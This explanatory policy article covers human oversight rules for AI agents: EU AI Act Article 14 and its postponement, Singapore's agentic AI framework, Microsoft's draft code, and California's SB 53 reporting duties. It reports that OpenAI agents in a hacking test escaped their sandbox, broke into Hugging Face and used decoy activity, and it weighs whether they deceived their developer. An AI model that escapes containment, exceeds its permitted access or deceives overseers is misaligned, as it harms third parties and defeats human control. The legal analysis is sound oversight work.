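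### Standards that hold or rise

The strongest legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

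Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, doesn't require human sign-off for every action. Its one strict approval rule requires two people, in most cases, to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. An ordinary coding agent isn't automatically high-risk, so the law generally doesn't regulate the approval prompts in Claude Code or Codex.

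The article was supposed to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The article's requirement hasn't changed, but people will wait at least sixteen months longer for its protection, and agents will probably become much more common in that time.

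Official guidance has moved faster, but it is voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organizations to limit what agents can access and to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends checking whether the human oversight works. Given approval fatigue, requiring approval at checkpoints is better than requiring it for every action. This leaves agents a good deal of autonomy for routine actions and is meant to save people's attention for the dangerous ones.

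Microsoft has drafted stricter rules for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the September draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test worked around the rules when they left their environment to look for answers.

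The draft code raises the written standard, but Microsoft had not yet used it in training and planned to use a revised version from 2027, so it is not evidence of how Microsoft's models behave today. A model can also break a rule it was trained on, so the code would need tests in which a model can finish the task only by cheating. The code would govern practice if Microsoft published the results of those tests and delayed a model that failed.

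### Would the law have required OpenAI to report the breach?

In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, an article for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) asserts that the Hugging Face incident would not have triggered reporting under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. He gives no legal argument for this.

The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, so neither required a report from OpenAI in July 2026. That may be different for a similar breach once the laws are in force.

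California's law, SB 53, had been in force since January. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and it defines four kinds. Two require death or bodily injury, which nobody has reported in this case. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The known harm to Hugging Face was far smaller.

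The fourth kind, which is more difficult, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out that behavior are exempt. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't cover escaping the test environment and deceiving OpenAI. But Bailey describes decoy activity during the attack on Hugging Face, and deceiving the victim isn't the same as deceiving the developer. Whether the law applied would depend on what the agents did to hide from OpenAI, and on whether their success showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

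Bailey is therefore right about two of the laws as they stood in July, and probably right about the third. An agent can escape its developer's control and break into another company without the incident clearly meeting California's definition, as long as nobody gets hurt and the damage stays below a billion dollars. Regulators could learn the most from near misses like these.
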